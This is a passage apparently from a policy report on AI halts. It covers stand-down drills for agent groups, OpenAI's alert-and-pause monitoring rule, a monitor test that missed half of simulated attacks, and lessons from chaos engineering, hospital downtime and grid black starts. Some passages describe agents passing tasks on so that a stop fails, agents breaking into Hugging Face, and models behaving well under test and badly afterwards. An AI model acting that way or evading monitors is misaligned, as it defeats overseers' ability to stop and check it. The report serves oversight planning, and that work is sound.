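Fable 5 also came back with a new filter. Anthropic says the filter blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. A hospital's triage model may also change during a halt, so the hospital should test it again before trusting its rankings.

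The June suspension is good evidence that a company can withdraw a model from the public within hours if the model runs on servers that the company or its partners control. Anthropic did this on a Friday evening, against its own wishes, for a product that it says had reached hundreds of millions of people. The suspension isn't evidence that a halt would work across dozens of providers in several countries, some of them outside the reach of American penalties, or for models that people have downloaded to their own machines.

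The suspension also did not test whether Anthropic could authenticate an order. Its leaders had spoken to senior officials that afternoon, so they had little reason to suspect a forgery when the letter came. In an AI halt, a provider might receive an unexpected order from an official whom nobody there had ever spoken to.

### Stand-down drills for groups of agents

Stopping an agent takes more than cutting off its model. The model reaches files, accounts and tools through software called a harness, which determines what the agent can do, according to Homeland Security News Wire. If someone tells the agent to stop and the model replies that it has stopped, the harness may still have a working password for the drug wholesaler's website. The stand-down drill therefore checks the agent's access as well as its activity.

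Suppose the imaginary hospital has three agents that work together. One counts stock, another orders drugs and a third books deliveries. The hospital could run the drill on a test copy of its systems in this order:

1. Staff list every agent, every account it can use and every system it can reach.
2. They give the agents ordinary work, including a marked test order that should go out an hour later.
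3. They send the stop command while all three agents are busy.
4. They check activity by looking for new orders, messages or changes to records, and by asking whoever plays the wholesaler whether the marked order arrived.
5. They check access by trying each account on the list, and every attempt should fail.

Each check finds faults that the other misses. If the agents stop acting but their passwords still work, somebody could restart them, or another program could use their accounts. If the passwords no longer work but the marked order arrives anyway, the ordering agent has already passed it to a system that nobody thought to stop.

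Testing the three agents one at a time would not be enough. The stock agent might stop correctly when tested alone, but in a group it could already have handed its task to the delivery agent, which would still be running.

Hospital staff should keep watching through at least one full round of each agent's regular work, which could take a week. If the ordering agent normally works at 7 a.m. on weekdays, an hour without activity on a Sunday night is no evidence that it has stopped.

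Homeland Security News Wire argues that organisations should not give agents access to their systems until they are sure the agents will obey an order to stop. This rule is demanding for a hospital whose agents already order its drugs, but the hospital could apply it to new agents first and then work through the existing ones, starting with those that can spend money or change patient records.

Some companies sell tools for this, such as the "Agent Kill Switch" from MuleSoft, which Salesforce owns. It can halt a single request, an agent or a whole company account, and block the passwords and keys the agent needs. The company says the stop holds even if the agent tries to get around it, Axios reports. A buyer can test that claim in a stand-down drill, with the supplier's staff out of the room.

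### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

A company may need to stop its own agents before any government has heard of a problem. OpenAI changed its procedures after the Hugging Face attack. It told Axios that an AI system monitors the reasoning agents write down as they work and alerts staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous. Staff must then pause the activity unless they confirm within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

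The rule makes stopping the default. Staff who are unsure don't have to prove that an agent is dangerous before they pause it, and they can't put off the decision indefinitely. A government could write a similar rule into its stop orders, so that a provider must switch off its models unless it finds within a set time that the order is a forgery. But a provider that couldn't reach the ministry would then have to obey a forged order, so the ministry's callback line would need staff day and night.

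Thirty minutes is also long enough for an agent to send many orders or messages while staff investigate, and the pause itself takes time. The fully automatic shutdowns that OpenAI wants for severe problems would shorten the delay, but nobody could recognise a false alarm before the agents stopped.

Response time is counted only from when the monitoring system raises an alert. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before its agents broke into Hugging Face. This is the company's own claim about an incident it had already studied, and a system that catches a known incident could still miss the next one.

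Anthropic has published a test of its own monitors, in which it ran 40 simulated attacks past them in ten trials. The monitors missed half of the attacks every time and caught only eight in all ten trials. The attacks were designed for the test, so the results don't give the rate for everyday misbehaviour, and the system belongs to a different company. But they do show that monitors can miss attacks, and a drill that begins with a ready-made alert tests only the staff's response.

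In a fuller test, outsiders would stage dangerous and harmless behaviour in a sealed test system without telling the staff on duty which is which. They would count how many dangerous cases triggered an alert, how many of those the staff wrongly dismissed, and how long the agents kept working before the pause. Suppose they stage 20 dangerous cases, the monitor flags 12, and staff dismiss three of those. Even if the staff paused the other nine within half an hour, the company would have stopped fewer than half of the 20. The outsiders would also count how many harmless cases the staff paused, because people who face false alarms every night may start dismissing alerts without looking.

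## Run services without AI: lessons from planned computer outages

After AI providers obey a stop order, hospitals, banks and power companies have to work without AI for days or longer. Large internet companies practise something similar by regularly switching off parts of their computer systems, often while customers are using them. In a disaster-recovery test, a company practises carrying on after losing something large, such as a data centre. Chaos engineering means causing controlled failures in working systems to find weaknesses before they lead to an accident.

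### How to interrupt a service on purpose

Basiri, Behnam and colleagues (2017) explain in *Chaos Engineering* how they run such tests at the video-streaming company Netflix. Their method resembles a medical trial. The last two steps below come from drills at other companies.

1. Define normal service with a number that matters to customers. Netflix counts how many videos people start each second, which follows a predictable daily pattern.
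2. Predict how a failure will affect that number.
3. Interrupt a small part of the service for a small share of users.
4. Compare those users with a similar group whose service still works.
5. Restore the part, using a plan prepared in advance.
6. Widen the test if the prediction was right. If it was wrong, fix the fault and repeat the test at the same size.

Basiri and colleagues give the example of Netflix's feature that remembers where a viewer stopped watching. If it fails, Netflix can start the video from the beginning. To check that this fallback is good enough, engineers would pick a small percentage of users, split them into two groups, make the feature fail for one, and see whether both groups start about the same number of videos. Engineers also watch technical measures, such as how busy the servers are, and may end a test early if these look wrong.

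Basiri and colleagues recommend testing the real service because a copy never matches it exactly. Other practitioners may be more cautious, since *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (2025), a review of writing on chaos engineering, found fewer sources on testing live systems than on defining normal service or making a prediction.

Netflix's best-known tool is Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down randomly chosen virtual machines (simulated computers that run the company's services). It runs only during working hours, when engineers can respond quickly. Basiri and colleagues say that all Netflix engineers now design their services to survive the loss of a machine.

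Netflix also rehearsed losing one of the three regions where it rented computers from Amazon, in a monthly exercise called Chaos Kong. Netflix could not switch off an Amazon region, so it sent that region's customers to the other two. This exercise can show whether the remaining regions can carry the load, but not what else breaks when a region's computers really stop.

### Google's drills and its planned Chubby outages

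Google's drills test people as well as machines. Its reliability engineers started the programme in 2006, according to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*. *Weathering the Unexpected*, an insider's account in Communications of the ACM, describes a yearly event that lasts several days and deliberately keeps key experts and managers from helping. At first, teams ran only safe tests of their own services. Some of these tests were not very useful, but they got people involved.

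Later, the organisers simulated an earthquake near Google's headquarters by shutting down a data centre in the area. Some teams tried to avoid the outage by moving their services to their desktop computers, but this failed because the organisers had disconnected the headquarters too. The shutdown also disrupted the login system, which locked most teams out of their computers. Unable to work, they went to dinner at the same time and overwhelmed the company's cafés.

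Many of the other faults were in procedures. Only one person found the emergency communications plan and joined the right conference call. In the next drill more than 100 people found it, but the line could hold only 40. The system for approving internal requests moved successfully to another site, but everyone who could approve requests or appoint substitutes was at the disconnected headquarters. During a simulated long power cut, staff at one data centre had to buy diesel but didn't know where to find the emergency spending procedure, and a colleague offered to put the six-figure bill on his own credit card.

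The imaginary hospital could have similar gaps. For example, its staff may look up emergency procedures with an AI assistant, which would be off.

Google's drills take up the time of hundreds of staff, and some have caused accidental outages and lost revenue. To limit the damage, Google excuses a service from the drill if its team already knows it would fail, but records the service as having failed. The hospital could likewise let a ward skip the live test if nobody there has learned the fallback, and record the ward as having failed.

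Google also switches off one system because it is too reliable. Chubby is a lock service, which programs use to agree on which of them may change something at a given moment. Its worldwide version failed so rarely that other teams built services that could not run without it, so its few failures caused outages that customers noticed. *Service Level Objectives*, a chapter of Google's book on running reliable services, describes the planned outages the company introduced in response. If real failures have not pushed Chubby below its availability target in a quarter, engineers take it down on purpose. Teams then discover that they depend on Chubby soon after they start to, while the change is still easy to undo.

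Reliable AI can create the same kind of dependence. If the hospital's ordering agent never fails, nobody has a reason to keep the wholesaler's direct number up to date. The hospital could switch off the agent for a few hours in any quarter when it hasn't failed on its own. An AI provider could also schedule outages for all its customers, which would reveal dependencies that no single hospital could find. Unlike Google, which interrupted its own teams, a provider would be interrupting paying customers, so a regulator would probably have to require the outages and make sure that hospitals had enough warning.

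### Facebook's drills and the outage of 4 October 2021

Facebook's programme dates from Hurricane Sandy in 2012. The storm spared the company's data centres in North Carolina and Virginia, but engineers began to wonder what would happen if they lost one, according to Data Center Knowledge (2016). They started with many small drills in which they redirected users to other data centres without cutting the power. SiliconANGLE (2016) reports that they took down a whole region in 2014.

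Veeraraghavan, Meza and colleagues, in *Maelstrom*, describe how the drills improved. The first tests took more than ten hours and were often interrupted when engineers discovered that one service needed another. The engineers built Maelstrom, a program that records these dependencies and moves services in the right order. It could eventually move all user traffic out of a data centre in less than 40 minutes. Facebook came to run several such tests a week at different times of day, along with stricter quarterly tests that isolated a data centre completely.

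Engineers kept finding unrecorded dependencies during the tests. In one test, they brought web traffic back to a data centre after 55 minutes, and errors rose because a supporting service was still off. The errors ended only when an operator restored that service, more than five hours later. The engineers then added the dependency to their instructions. Facebook used Maelstrom in more than 100 real incidents.

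The method assumed that a disaster would affect only part of Facebook's infrastructure, leaving a healthy data centre to take over. On 4 October 2021, none was available because a command issued during routine maintenance had disconnected the data centres from each other. According to Engadget's *Facebook explains how its October 4th outage started*, the command was meant to check the network connecting them, and a bug stopped the audit system from blocking it.

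Facebook's name servers, which help the rest of the internet find the company, were still running. But they could not reach the data centres, so they withdrew the routes to themselves, according to a report in Communications of the ACM. The outage lasted about six hours and also affected the company's internal tools, according to Richard (2022), in *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously*.

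Facebook (2021) said that its drills had given staff the experience to bring services back and manage the rising load, and that no further systemwide failure followed. This is weak evidence of how much the drills helped, because the company was judging its own programme. Facebook also acknowledged that it had never rehearsed losing the network between its data centres. This admission is more useful to planners. With no other provider to take over the work, an AI halt would be closer to losing the whole network than to losing one data centre.

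The company, now called Meta, has since made its drills harsher. By 2023 it was shutting down a whole region's servers in an orderly way and then restoring them, according to @Scale (2023). Meta's *Lights Out, Systems On* (2026) describes cutting a region's power without preparing the region first. Engineers worked up to this by testing new regions before they opened, then copies of working regions, then the smallest working regions, and finally large ones.

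Meta decided beforehand that it would accept brief errors and a limited number of failed server racks, but not lost data, permanent damage to buildings or lasting effects outside the region. So far, these tests have mostly covered storage and databases, and Meta is still working towards cutting the power to regions that are serving customers.

Meta also makes its engineers practise with their recovery tools. Lopreiato, Iyengar and colleagues (2026), in *(Almost) Fail & Tell*, describe an incident in which a faulty software change stopped the program that starts other programs in one data centre. Engineers could not undo the change in the usual way, so they used a separate set of tools to restart the program. Major outages are so rare that engineers seldom use these tools, and the company now requires team drills.

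### What happens to patients when hospital computers fail

Most hospitals have written procedures for downtime, when staff cannot use the electronic records. Staff typically write notes and orders on paper, phone or carry the orders to the pharmacy and laboratory, and type everything in when the computers are working again. Johns Hopkins rehearsed this kind of work in its simulated outage.

Ransomware attacks show what can happen when hospitals have to work without their computers for weeks. In these attacks, criminals lock an organisation's computers and demand payment. *Characteristics of short-term acute care hospitals that experienced a ransomware attack* reports attacks on 163 of 4,531 American hospitals between 2016 and 2021.

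A ransomware attack on one hospital can harm patients at another. Dameff, Tully and colleagues (2023), in *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US*, studied two emergency departments whose own computers were working while those of a neighbouring health care organisation were under attack for a month. The two departments had 6,114 visits before the attack, 7,039 during the attack and recovery, and 6,704 afterwards. Ambulance arrivals and waiting times rose, and more patients left without being seen.

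The effect on the most urgent patients may have been severe. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, a systematic review, cites a study of people whose hearts stopped outside hospital. At hospitals near one under attack, the share who survived with good brain function fell from 40% to 4.5%. The 4.5% could be as few as one patient in 22, so chance may explain part of the drop. But the drop is consistent with the longer waits, and a cardiac arrest leaves little time to find another hospital.

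Evidence from Britain is mixed. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) compared hospital records from the week of the 2017 attack with a baseline. Total activity across all English hospital trusts did not change significantly, but infected hospitals admitted about 6% fewer patients a day. *Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality* found that hospitals affected by WannaCry had a mortality index about seven points higher in 2017. The attack probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because the disruption lasted about a week and the index covers the full year. Hospitals with outdated computers may also have had other problems.

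None of these studies measured how safely staff worked on paper. Infected hospitals may have admitted fewer patients because their paper procedures were slow, or because managers turned patients away as a precaution. An AI halt should disrupt each hospital less than ransomware does, provided staff can still use their electronic records without AI. But the hospitals in the American studies had neighbours with working computers, whereas a halt would leave every hospital in the region short of capacity at once.

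### A yearly test for the whole securities industry

Since 2003 SIFMA, the American securities industry's trade association, has led a yearly exercise in which firms connect to the markets from backup sites and send test orders. According to SIFMA's *2025 Securities Industry Business Continuity Test* (2026), about 100 securities firms and more than 80 exchanges, payment systems and other market organisations took part on Saturday 25 October 2025. They made about 1,100 connections, and about 98% of the test transactions succeeded.

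The test was fairly easy. Participation was voluntary, the transactions followed a script, and no real trading depended on the result. At least one side of each connection had to work from a backup site, but firms that normally ran several sites at once did not have to shut any of them down. SIFMA also counted a connection as successful if somebody fixed a fault during the test, although in a real emergency customers would have had to wait for that repair.

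Even so, the exercise revealed network faults, wrong settings and backup systems that were hard to start. SIFMA says the same kinds of problems appear every year at different organisations, so an anonymous list of them would help other firms prepare. A joint test of working without AI should record every fault, including those staff fixed on the day, and how long each repair took.

### An AI-free shift for a ward, a hospital and a region

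The imaginary hospital can combine these methods in an AI-free shift, a 12-hour version of the AI-free day. It should first test each fallback separately. The shift can then start in one ward and expand to the whole hospital and later to the region. The figures below are invented, and each hospital would have to set its own.

| Stage | AI that goes off | What to measure | When to widen |
|---|---|---|---|
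| One ward, 12 hours | Drug ordering, bed assignment and staff rotas for 24 patients | Doses given on time, minutes to fill an empty bed, hours of help from other departments | At least 90% of doses on time, against 95% normally, on two day shifts and one night shift |
| Whole hospital, 12 hours | The same tasks on every ward, and triage | Minutes until a nurse ranks each arriving patient, patients who leave unseen, serious errors, hours needed to clear the backlog | No rise in serious errors, and a backlog that staff can clear within a day |
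| Region, 12 hours | All AI at the hospitals, the ambulance service and their main suppliers | Ambulance waiting times, patients sent outside the region, late deliveries | Repeat with a longer shift once every hospital has passed |

Hospital managers choose two similar wards and draw lots to decide which one loses its AI. They predict in writing that this ward will still give at least 90% of doses on time. If 120 doses are due on each ward, the ward with AI might give 114 on time (95%) and the other 102 (85%). Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large, so managers restore the AI and look for the cause. They might find that the pharmacist's handwritten orders missed the afternoon delivery, change the ordering time, and repeat the test on one ward. A result of 110 doses, or about 92%, would be too close to normal to interpret after one shift, which is one reason to require three shifts.

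Staff should know that a test is coming but not where. Jesse Robbins told a panel in Communications of the ACM that when he designed Amazon's outage exercises, he announced their scale to the whole company but not which data centre would go down. The hospital could likewise announce the month of the test and tell the chosen ward only at the start of its shift. It would also need abort rules, set in advance, that define when the test must stop immediately.

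A hospital ward can pass a test because other departments help it. Suppose a coordinator spends two hours of a 12-hour shift assigning the ward's beds on a spreadsheet. A full test of all 15 wards would need 30 hours of coordinators' time, but the hospital's two coordinators can work only 24 hours between them. The hospital would have to train a third person before widening the test. Managers can spot this shortage in advance only if they log every hour of outside help during the ward tests.

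The exercise includes triage at this stage, after separate tests. A senior nurse checks a sample of the rankings, as on an AI-free day. Managers also time how long staff need afterwards to enter the paper records, since a hospital still entering them three days later could not safely run the exercise two days in a row.

A regional drill should start with two hospitals that share a wholesaler, to test whether it can serve both by telephone. The region's other hospitals, its ambulance service and the remaining suppliers then join on an ordinary weekday. Hospitals outside the region keep their AI and can take patients if something goes wrong. Each patient sent to them counts against the region's results, because in a real halt those hospitals would be struggling too. A hospital that refuses to take part should be recorded as a failure, as at Google.

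### Why people are harder to test than spare computers

The internet companies mostly move work from one set of computers to an identical set elsewhere. For example, *That time we unplugged a data center to test our disaster readiness* describes a Dropbox file-storage system that was built to withstand the loss of a data centre, since it already served customers from several at once. In an AI halt, a hospital has to hand the AI's work to people and older tools instead. They will probably be slower, and some of the people may have lost the necessary skills or never had them.

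The hospital therefore has to predict how far service will fall, whereas Netflix predicts that service will stay normal. The hospital then has to compare its prediction with the lowest output it has decided it can accept. If it can't reach even that minimum, repeating the test will not help.

Mistakes are also more serious in a hospital. A Netflix viewer in the wrong group has to find their place in a film again, but a patient could miss a dose of insulin. Testing on fewer patients isn't enough, because each of them would still need protection. The hospital has to put extra staff on the ward to catch mistakes, and exclude their work when it measures output so that the fallback doesn't look stronger than it is.

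Staff also get tired, whereas a spare computer that handles a full load for several hours will usually handle it the next day. Once the hospital has passed the single-shift test, it should run the ward without AI for three or four days in a row on its normal rota, and compare errors and overtime on the last day with those on the first.

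## Rehearse the restart: black-start drills on power grids

When an AI halt ends, the imaginary hospital's ordering agent will be of little use until the wholesaler's systems are running too. Power engineers face a similar problem after a total blackout, because most large power stations need electricity to start, mainly for pumps, fans and controls. Engineers have to begin with a few generators that can start without outside electricity and build up the grid from there, which they call a black start.

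### How engineers restart a dead grid

1. Operators open the switches that connect lines and customers, so that the first generator doesn't have to supply a whole region at once.
2. They start a self-starting unit, often a hydroelectric plant or a gas turbine with its own batteries or diesel engine.
3. They send its power along a chosen line, called a cranking path, to a larger power station, which uses the power to start its own machines.
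4. They connect customers in small blocks as more generators come on.
5. Other teams do the same elsewhere, which creates several separate networks called islands. Operators then join the islands together.

The blocks in step 4 are small because a sudden large load can slow a generator so much that safety equipment disconnects it. The generator's speed sets the frequency of the current, normally 50 cycles per second in Europe and 60 in North America. Suppose a black-start unit is supplying 20 megawatts. Connecting a village that needs 1 megawatt raises its load by 5%, which it can probably absorb, but connecting a district that needs 20 megawatts doubles its load and would probably stop it. A district also draws more power than usual just after a blackout, because its fridges and heaters all start together.

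Too little demand causes trouble as well, since many large plants can't run steadily at very low output. Operators may therefore connect a factory with steady demand before a more important customer that has its own generator. AEMO, which operates Australia's main grid, lists stable demand, flexible generators, and control of frequency and voltage among the services that support an island, and it asked for the freedom to buy these services as well as black-start units (AEMO, 2025).

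Before joining two islands, operators have to match their voltage, their frequency and the timing of their current. Closing the switch too early can damage equipment or shut down both islands.

Batteries limit how long a restart can take. In a blackout, the switches and instruments in substations run on batteries, and so do many of the radios and telephones that operators use to direct the work. If the batteries in a substation run flat before power arrives, a crew has to drive there and operate it by hand.

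### What operators must test

NERC, which organised the American year-2000 drills, now writes reliability standards for the North American grid. *Reliability Standard EOP-005-3* requires each transmission operator to verify at least every five years that its restoration plan works. The operator must check that the black-start units can supply enough power for the cranking paths and that it knows how much demand to connect and where. It must also keep the current plan in its main and backup control rooms, on paper or electronically.

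The standard accepts analysis of a real event, computer simulation, or a test as proof, so an operator can comply without putting power through a single cranking path. NERC separately requires tests of the black-start units and restoration drills for operators. NERC's *Reliability Standard EOP-006-3* also requires a plan for each wider region, so that neighbouring companies coordinate their restarts. FERC, the US energy regulator, still listed both standards in a 2025 document.

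Testing more than the minimum seems to be useful. Daily Energy Insider's *Federal study finds grid operators have sufficient blackstart resources* reports that tests helped utilities correct their restoration plans and the computer models behind them. The study recommended that more companies test their plans, but left the decision to them.

Most of a restart is still too disruptive to rehearse on a working grid, because operators would have to cut off their customers first.

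| Part of the restart | Usual test | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Self-starting unit | Live: engineers start it without outside power | Whether it starts in the weather or emergency that caused the blackout |
| Telephones, radios and their backup power | Live: engineers test the links and run them on backup power | Whether every company's links last as long as the restart |
| Cranking path to a larger plant | Mostly simulated, with some live tests | Whether the larger plant starts |
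| Connecting customers and joining islands | Simulated in operator training | How real demand and small solar systems behave |
| Restart of a whole country | Simulated | How long it takes |

Communications systems are among the easiest parts of a restart to test live. To apply a European code, NESO, Britain's electricity system operator, drew up plans that call for testing these systems at least every year and their backup power at least every five years. National exercises such as GridEx rehearse decisions and communication without blacking out a region.

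Military bases can go further because they control both the generators and the customers. In a black start exercise, a base disconnects from the public grid, restarts on its own power, checks that critical work continues, and reconnects. The US Department of Defense had held five of these exercises, according to a 2024 paper cited in EIS Council's *Why the World's Leading Organizations Run Black Start Exercises*.

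### Britain's deadline at the end of 2026

Britain sets targets for how quickly power must return after a national outage. From 31 December 2026, NESO must be able to restore 60% of regional demand within 24 hours and all demand within five days, according to its *Assurance Framework 2025–26* (2024). NESO says the 24-hour target applies in each of seven restoration regions, so a fast recovery around London could not make up for a slow one in Scotland. In its *Electricity System Restoration Standard*, NESO said it expected to need more restoration services, including from non-traditional sources.

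As of October 2026, it is unclear whether Britain will meet the deadline. When NESO consulted on its *Assurance Framework 2026–27*, it asked network companies and restoration contractors whether they were confident that by December 2026 they could deliver the first block of demand within two and a half hours of an outage being declared, so it did not take this for granted. Ofgem, the energy regulator, later judged that NESO had met expectations on seven of eight objectives in the year to March 2026, according to Morrisey's *Reflecting on Ofgem’s assessment of NESO’s performance*. But the objectives were broad, so a good overall rating is weak evidence of how fast Britain could restart its grid.

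Even if Britain were declared ready to restart its grid, the evidence would come mostly from simulations and tests of separate parts. The restart target is still useful because drill organisers can compare each simulated restart with a fixed number of hours. An AI halt plan could set similar targets for each region, such as the share of hospital appointments that must be restored within a week.

### A live black start on Plum Island

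In November 2018, DARPA, the US military's research agency, rehearsed a black start on real power lines. It held the exercise on Plum Island, off Long Island, New York, where it could isolate a small network from the wider grid. Edwards (2018), in *DARPA Mimics Power Grid Cyber Attack Through ‘Black Start’ Exercise*, reports that the exercise lasted seven days and involved at least 100 people.

In the drill's scenario, a cyberattack had shut down the grid. Participants used a generator to restore power one substation at a time, and two mock utilities worked to synchronise their systems, according to CyberScoop. One team of researchers defended the network while another attacked it whenever the operators seemed to be getting ahead, Defense One (2018) reports. The lines carried 13,200 volts and DARPA was testing seven research projects, according to E&E News' *Grid planners put ‘black start’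 technology to the test*. Walter Weiss, who ran the programme, wanted to push each tool until it failed.

DARPA held two exercises in laboratories, then a smaller one on the island, before the seven-day event. The physical site mattered because some tools had been built on untested assumptions. Tim Yardley, a researcher who worked on the test site, said in University of Illinois' *Illinois Principal Research Scientist examines power grid restoration* that some of those assumptions probably wouldn't hold in a real restoration.

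Attackers can also delay a restart by falsifying instrument readings. In an article by DARPA (2021), Weiss said that if a control room's screens show that a substation has power when it doesn't, nobody will try to restore it, and a whole area may stay dark.

The network on Plum Island was small, with miniature substations and extra safeguards for the people working on them. The exercise therefore tested tools and teamwork under attack but gives no estimate of how long a real region would take to restart.

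### Texas's black-start units in February 2021

Texas came close to needing a black start during a winter storm in February 2021. FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages* (2021) reports that an average of 34,000 megawatts of generation, nearly half of the Texas grid's record winter demand, was out for more than two days. The grid operator, ERCOT, kept the rest of the system running by deliberately cutting power to some customers.

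The cold also disabled many of the units that ERCOT would have used to restart the grid. Of the 28 units, 23 (82%) had an outage, produced less than normal or failed to start at some point in the storm, according to Heins in *Texas power grid too reliant on natural gas*, which reproduces a news article on the federal inquiry. All 28 used natural gas as their main fuel, so a gas shortage could have affected every one.

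Despite the 82% figure, more than five units may have been available at any one time, because a unit that stopped on Monday could have been running again on Wednesday, and one with reduced output might still have started a larger plant. But the Austin American-Statesman's *Texans pay millions for units that can restart power grid* found that a unit at the W.A. Parish power station shut down while the grid was close to collapse. Its owner was due more than $1.5 million over two years for keeping it ready. A 48-megawatt unit near San Antonio was out at nearly the same time.

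Because the grid never collapsed, nobody found out whether the remaining units could have restarted it. Regulators followed up with FERC and NERC's *Blackstart and Next-Start Resource Availability in the Texas Interconnection* (2023), a study of how these units cope with extreme cold. NERC's *Blackstart Resource Availability and Readiness in the Eastern and Western Interconnections* (2025) covers the rest of the continental US grid.

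A contract to keep a fallback ready is weak evidence that the fallback will work, unless the buyer tests it under the conditions it is meant for. If the hospital pays a staffing agency to supply coordinators during an AI halt, it should ask how many other hospitals have the same contract and whether the agency uses AI to find its staff.

### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

At 12:33 p.m. Spanish time on 28 April 2025, the grids of continental Spain and Portugal collapsed in less than 90 seconds, and more than 50 million people lost power. *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, summarises the final report of a panel of 49 experts. The panel found no single cause. Voltage rose quickly, generators disconnected to protect themselves, and each disconnection pushed the voltage higher. Automatic defences worked as intended, but engineers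 had designed them mainly for shortages of generation, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

Spain's operators restarted the grid by bringing in power from France and Morocco while black-starting hydroelectric plants inside the country. The table combines times from ENTSO-E (2025), Power Peak Digest and Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025).

| Spanish time | Event | Time since the blackout |
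|---|---|---|
| 12:44 | First line from France is live | 11 minutes |
| 13:04 | Line from Morocco is live | 31 minutes |
| 15:30 | Eight black-start islands are running in Spain | About 3 hours |
| 16:11 | Portugal's first black-start plant starts after failed attempts | 3 hours 38 minutes |
| 17:26 | Portugal's second black-start plant starts after failed attempts | 4 hours 53 minutes |
| 18:36 | First line between Spain and Portugal is live | 6 hours 3 minutes |
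| 00:22 | Portugal's transmission grid is complete | 11 hours 49 minutes |
| About 04:00 | Spain's transmission grid is complete | About 15½ hours |
| 07:00 | 99.95% of Spanish demand is back | 18 hours 27 minutes |

Portugal had only two power stations with black-start capability, and both failed at first before succeeding. In Spain, according to Power Magazine's account of the final report, attempts to build islands (sections of the grid running separately from the rest) failed in Galicia, East Asturias, Cantabria, Levante, Toledo and Andalusia. Operators had to restore those regions from neighbouring ones.

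The panel found several reasons for the delays. Some black-start units were hard to start. Operators had trouble keeping islands stable because they couldn't control the wind and solar power feeding into them, and often couldn't see how much there was. Voice links failed at local distribution companies and power stations, though the transmission operators' own telephone systems kept working. Even so, heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* calls the recovery a masterstroke for an outage of this size.

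Outside help explains part of that success. A line from France was live 11 minutes after the collapse, long before most of the islands were running. If France had lost power too, Spain would have depended on black starts, which failed in six areas. Britain's target of 60% in 24 hours is slower than the Spanish result, but Britain has no overland line to a neighbour that could help.

The panel recommended realistic black-start tests at least every three years, including tests of whether a plant can run an island. Digital Substation adds that operators should also test after significant changes to the equipment that controls voltage or protects the plant, which would catch the kind of fault that ruined GitLab's backups. European law already required some black-start providers to test every three years, so the panel's emphasis on realism matters more than the interval. The panel also recommended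 joint restart training at least every three years for grid companies and their major users, and at least 24 hours of voice communication that doesn't depend on public networks. All of these recommendations are voluntary.

### Restart order for services after an AI halt

The hospital needs a restart order before a halt begins, because unrecorded dependencies are hard to find while everything is off. The order should restore ordinary services before any AI. The steps below are invented for the hospital, and "release" means the authorities have checked a model and allowed it to run again.

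| Order | What restarts | What must be ready first | Check before the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Electronic records, with their AI features off | Network, and people at the supplier's support desk | Staff can open and save a patient's record |
| 2 | Normal deliveries from the wholesaler | People answering its telephones | A test order arrives on time |
| 3 | Entry of the paper records | Step 1, and extra typists | The stock on screen matches a count of the shelves |
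| 4 | Scheduling AI | Step 3, and release | The coordinator finds no serious error in a day's schedule |
| 5 | Drug-ordering agent | Steps 2 and 3, and release | The pharmacist approves every order for a week |
| 6 | Triage AI | Steps 1 and 3, and release | A senior nurse compares its rankings with the nurses' own |

Step 3 prevents the hospital equivalent of a false reading at a substation. Suppose the computer showed eight days' supply of insulin when the halt began, and staff recorded what they used on paper. When the halt ends, three days' supply is left on the shelf, but the computer still shows eight. If the agent restarts at once, it won't order more, and the pharmacy will run out three days later while the computer still shows five days' supply.

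Hospitals also have to restart in small blocks, like districts on a grid. Suppose a wholesaler can process 200 orders a day, and each of its 20 hospitals has 30 overdue orders. If all the hospitals turn their ordering agents back on in one morning, the wholesaler receives 600 orders and needs three days to clear them, with urgent orders mixed in with routine ones. If five hospitals restart each day, it receives 150 orders a day and keeps up. The region then takes four days to restart, and someone has to decide which hospitals go first.

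Fallback staff should stay on duty until the AI has worked reliably for some time, since a restart can fail, as restarts did in Galicia and Andalusia. The hospital can rehearse its restart at the end of every live test, when it must turn the AI back on anyway. It should time each step and record anything that failed because something else was still off. Facebook's engineers found a missing dependency this way.

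A country that halts AI alone could get some help from abroad, as Spain did from France. Foreign wholesalers and support desks would be working normally, and foreign experts could use their own AI to examine the halted models. In a worldwide halt, every country would have to restart with its own resources.

### AI systems that may not be safe to restart

Operators restarting a power grid know the normal frequency and voltage they must restore, and their instruments show within seconds whether a generator matches them. An AI system has no such reference values, and if the authorities halted it because they suspected it was dangerous, restoring it to its previous state may bring back the danger.

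The authorities therefore have to decide separately whether to restart each model, and they may never restart some of them. In Gruetzemacher's "safe mode", which resembles an electrical island, engineers could run one model with no access to other systems and connect it only after it has passed their checks. But the checks would be weaker than those on a generator, because a model could behave well in a test and badly afterwards.

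The checks may also depend on AI. OpenAI, for example, uses an AI system to monitor its agents. If a halt stops the monitors too, nobody can use them to decide whether the agents are safe, just as most power stations can't start without outside power. The authorities would need the equivalent of a black-start unit, made up of specialists, records and simpler software that can examine a model without advanced AI. They should list these resources in advance and rehearse with them.

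Checking would also take time. Suppose 60 models await release, each check takes a team two weeks, and the country has four qualified teams. The last models would return after 30 weeks. The hospital's triage model might be among them, so a fallback that lasts only a few days would not be enough. The authorities could shorten the wait for essential services by first checking the models that many of them share, such as those built into hospital records systems. They should not put a model first merely because it has the most customers.

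Officials can rehearse these decisions with a blind test like the one for monitoring systems. Outside experts plant a dangerous fault in some test copies of models, and examiners decide which copies to release without knowing which are faulty. The experts should count both the faulty copies released and the sound ones held back, because holding back a sound model in a real halt would keep some service on its fallback longer than necessary.

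## Rehearse the national response: GridEx, Cyber Storm and Locked Shields

During an AI halt, ministries, AI providers and essential services would have to make joint decisions, such as which models the examiners check first and which hospitals restart first. Few of the people involved have rehearsed together. Power companies, software firms and armed forces already hold large joint exercises for cyberattacks, and an AI halt exercise could borrow much of its design from GridEx, Cyber Storm and Locked Shields.

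### How the organisers run each exercise

GridEx simulates an attack on the North American power grid. NERC's Electricity Information Sharing and Analysis Center (E-ISAC), through which power companies warn each other of threats, has run it every other year since November 2011. For two days of "distributed play", staff at hundreds of organisations respond from their own workplaces. According to the American Public Power Association, the E-ISAC writes a core scenario and each company adapts it to its own equipment.

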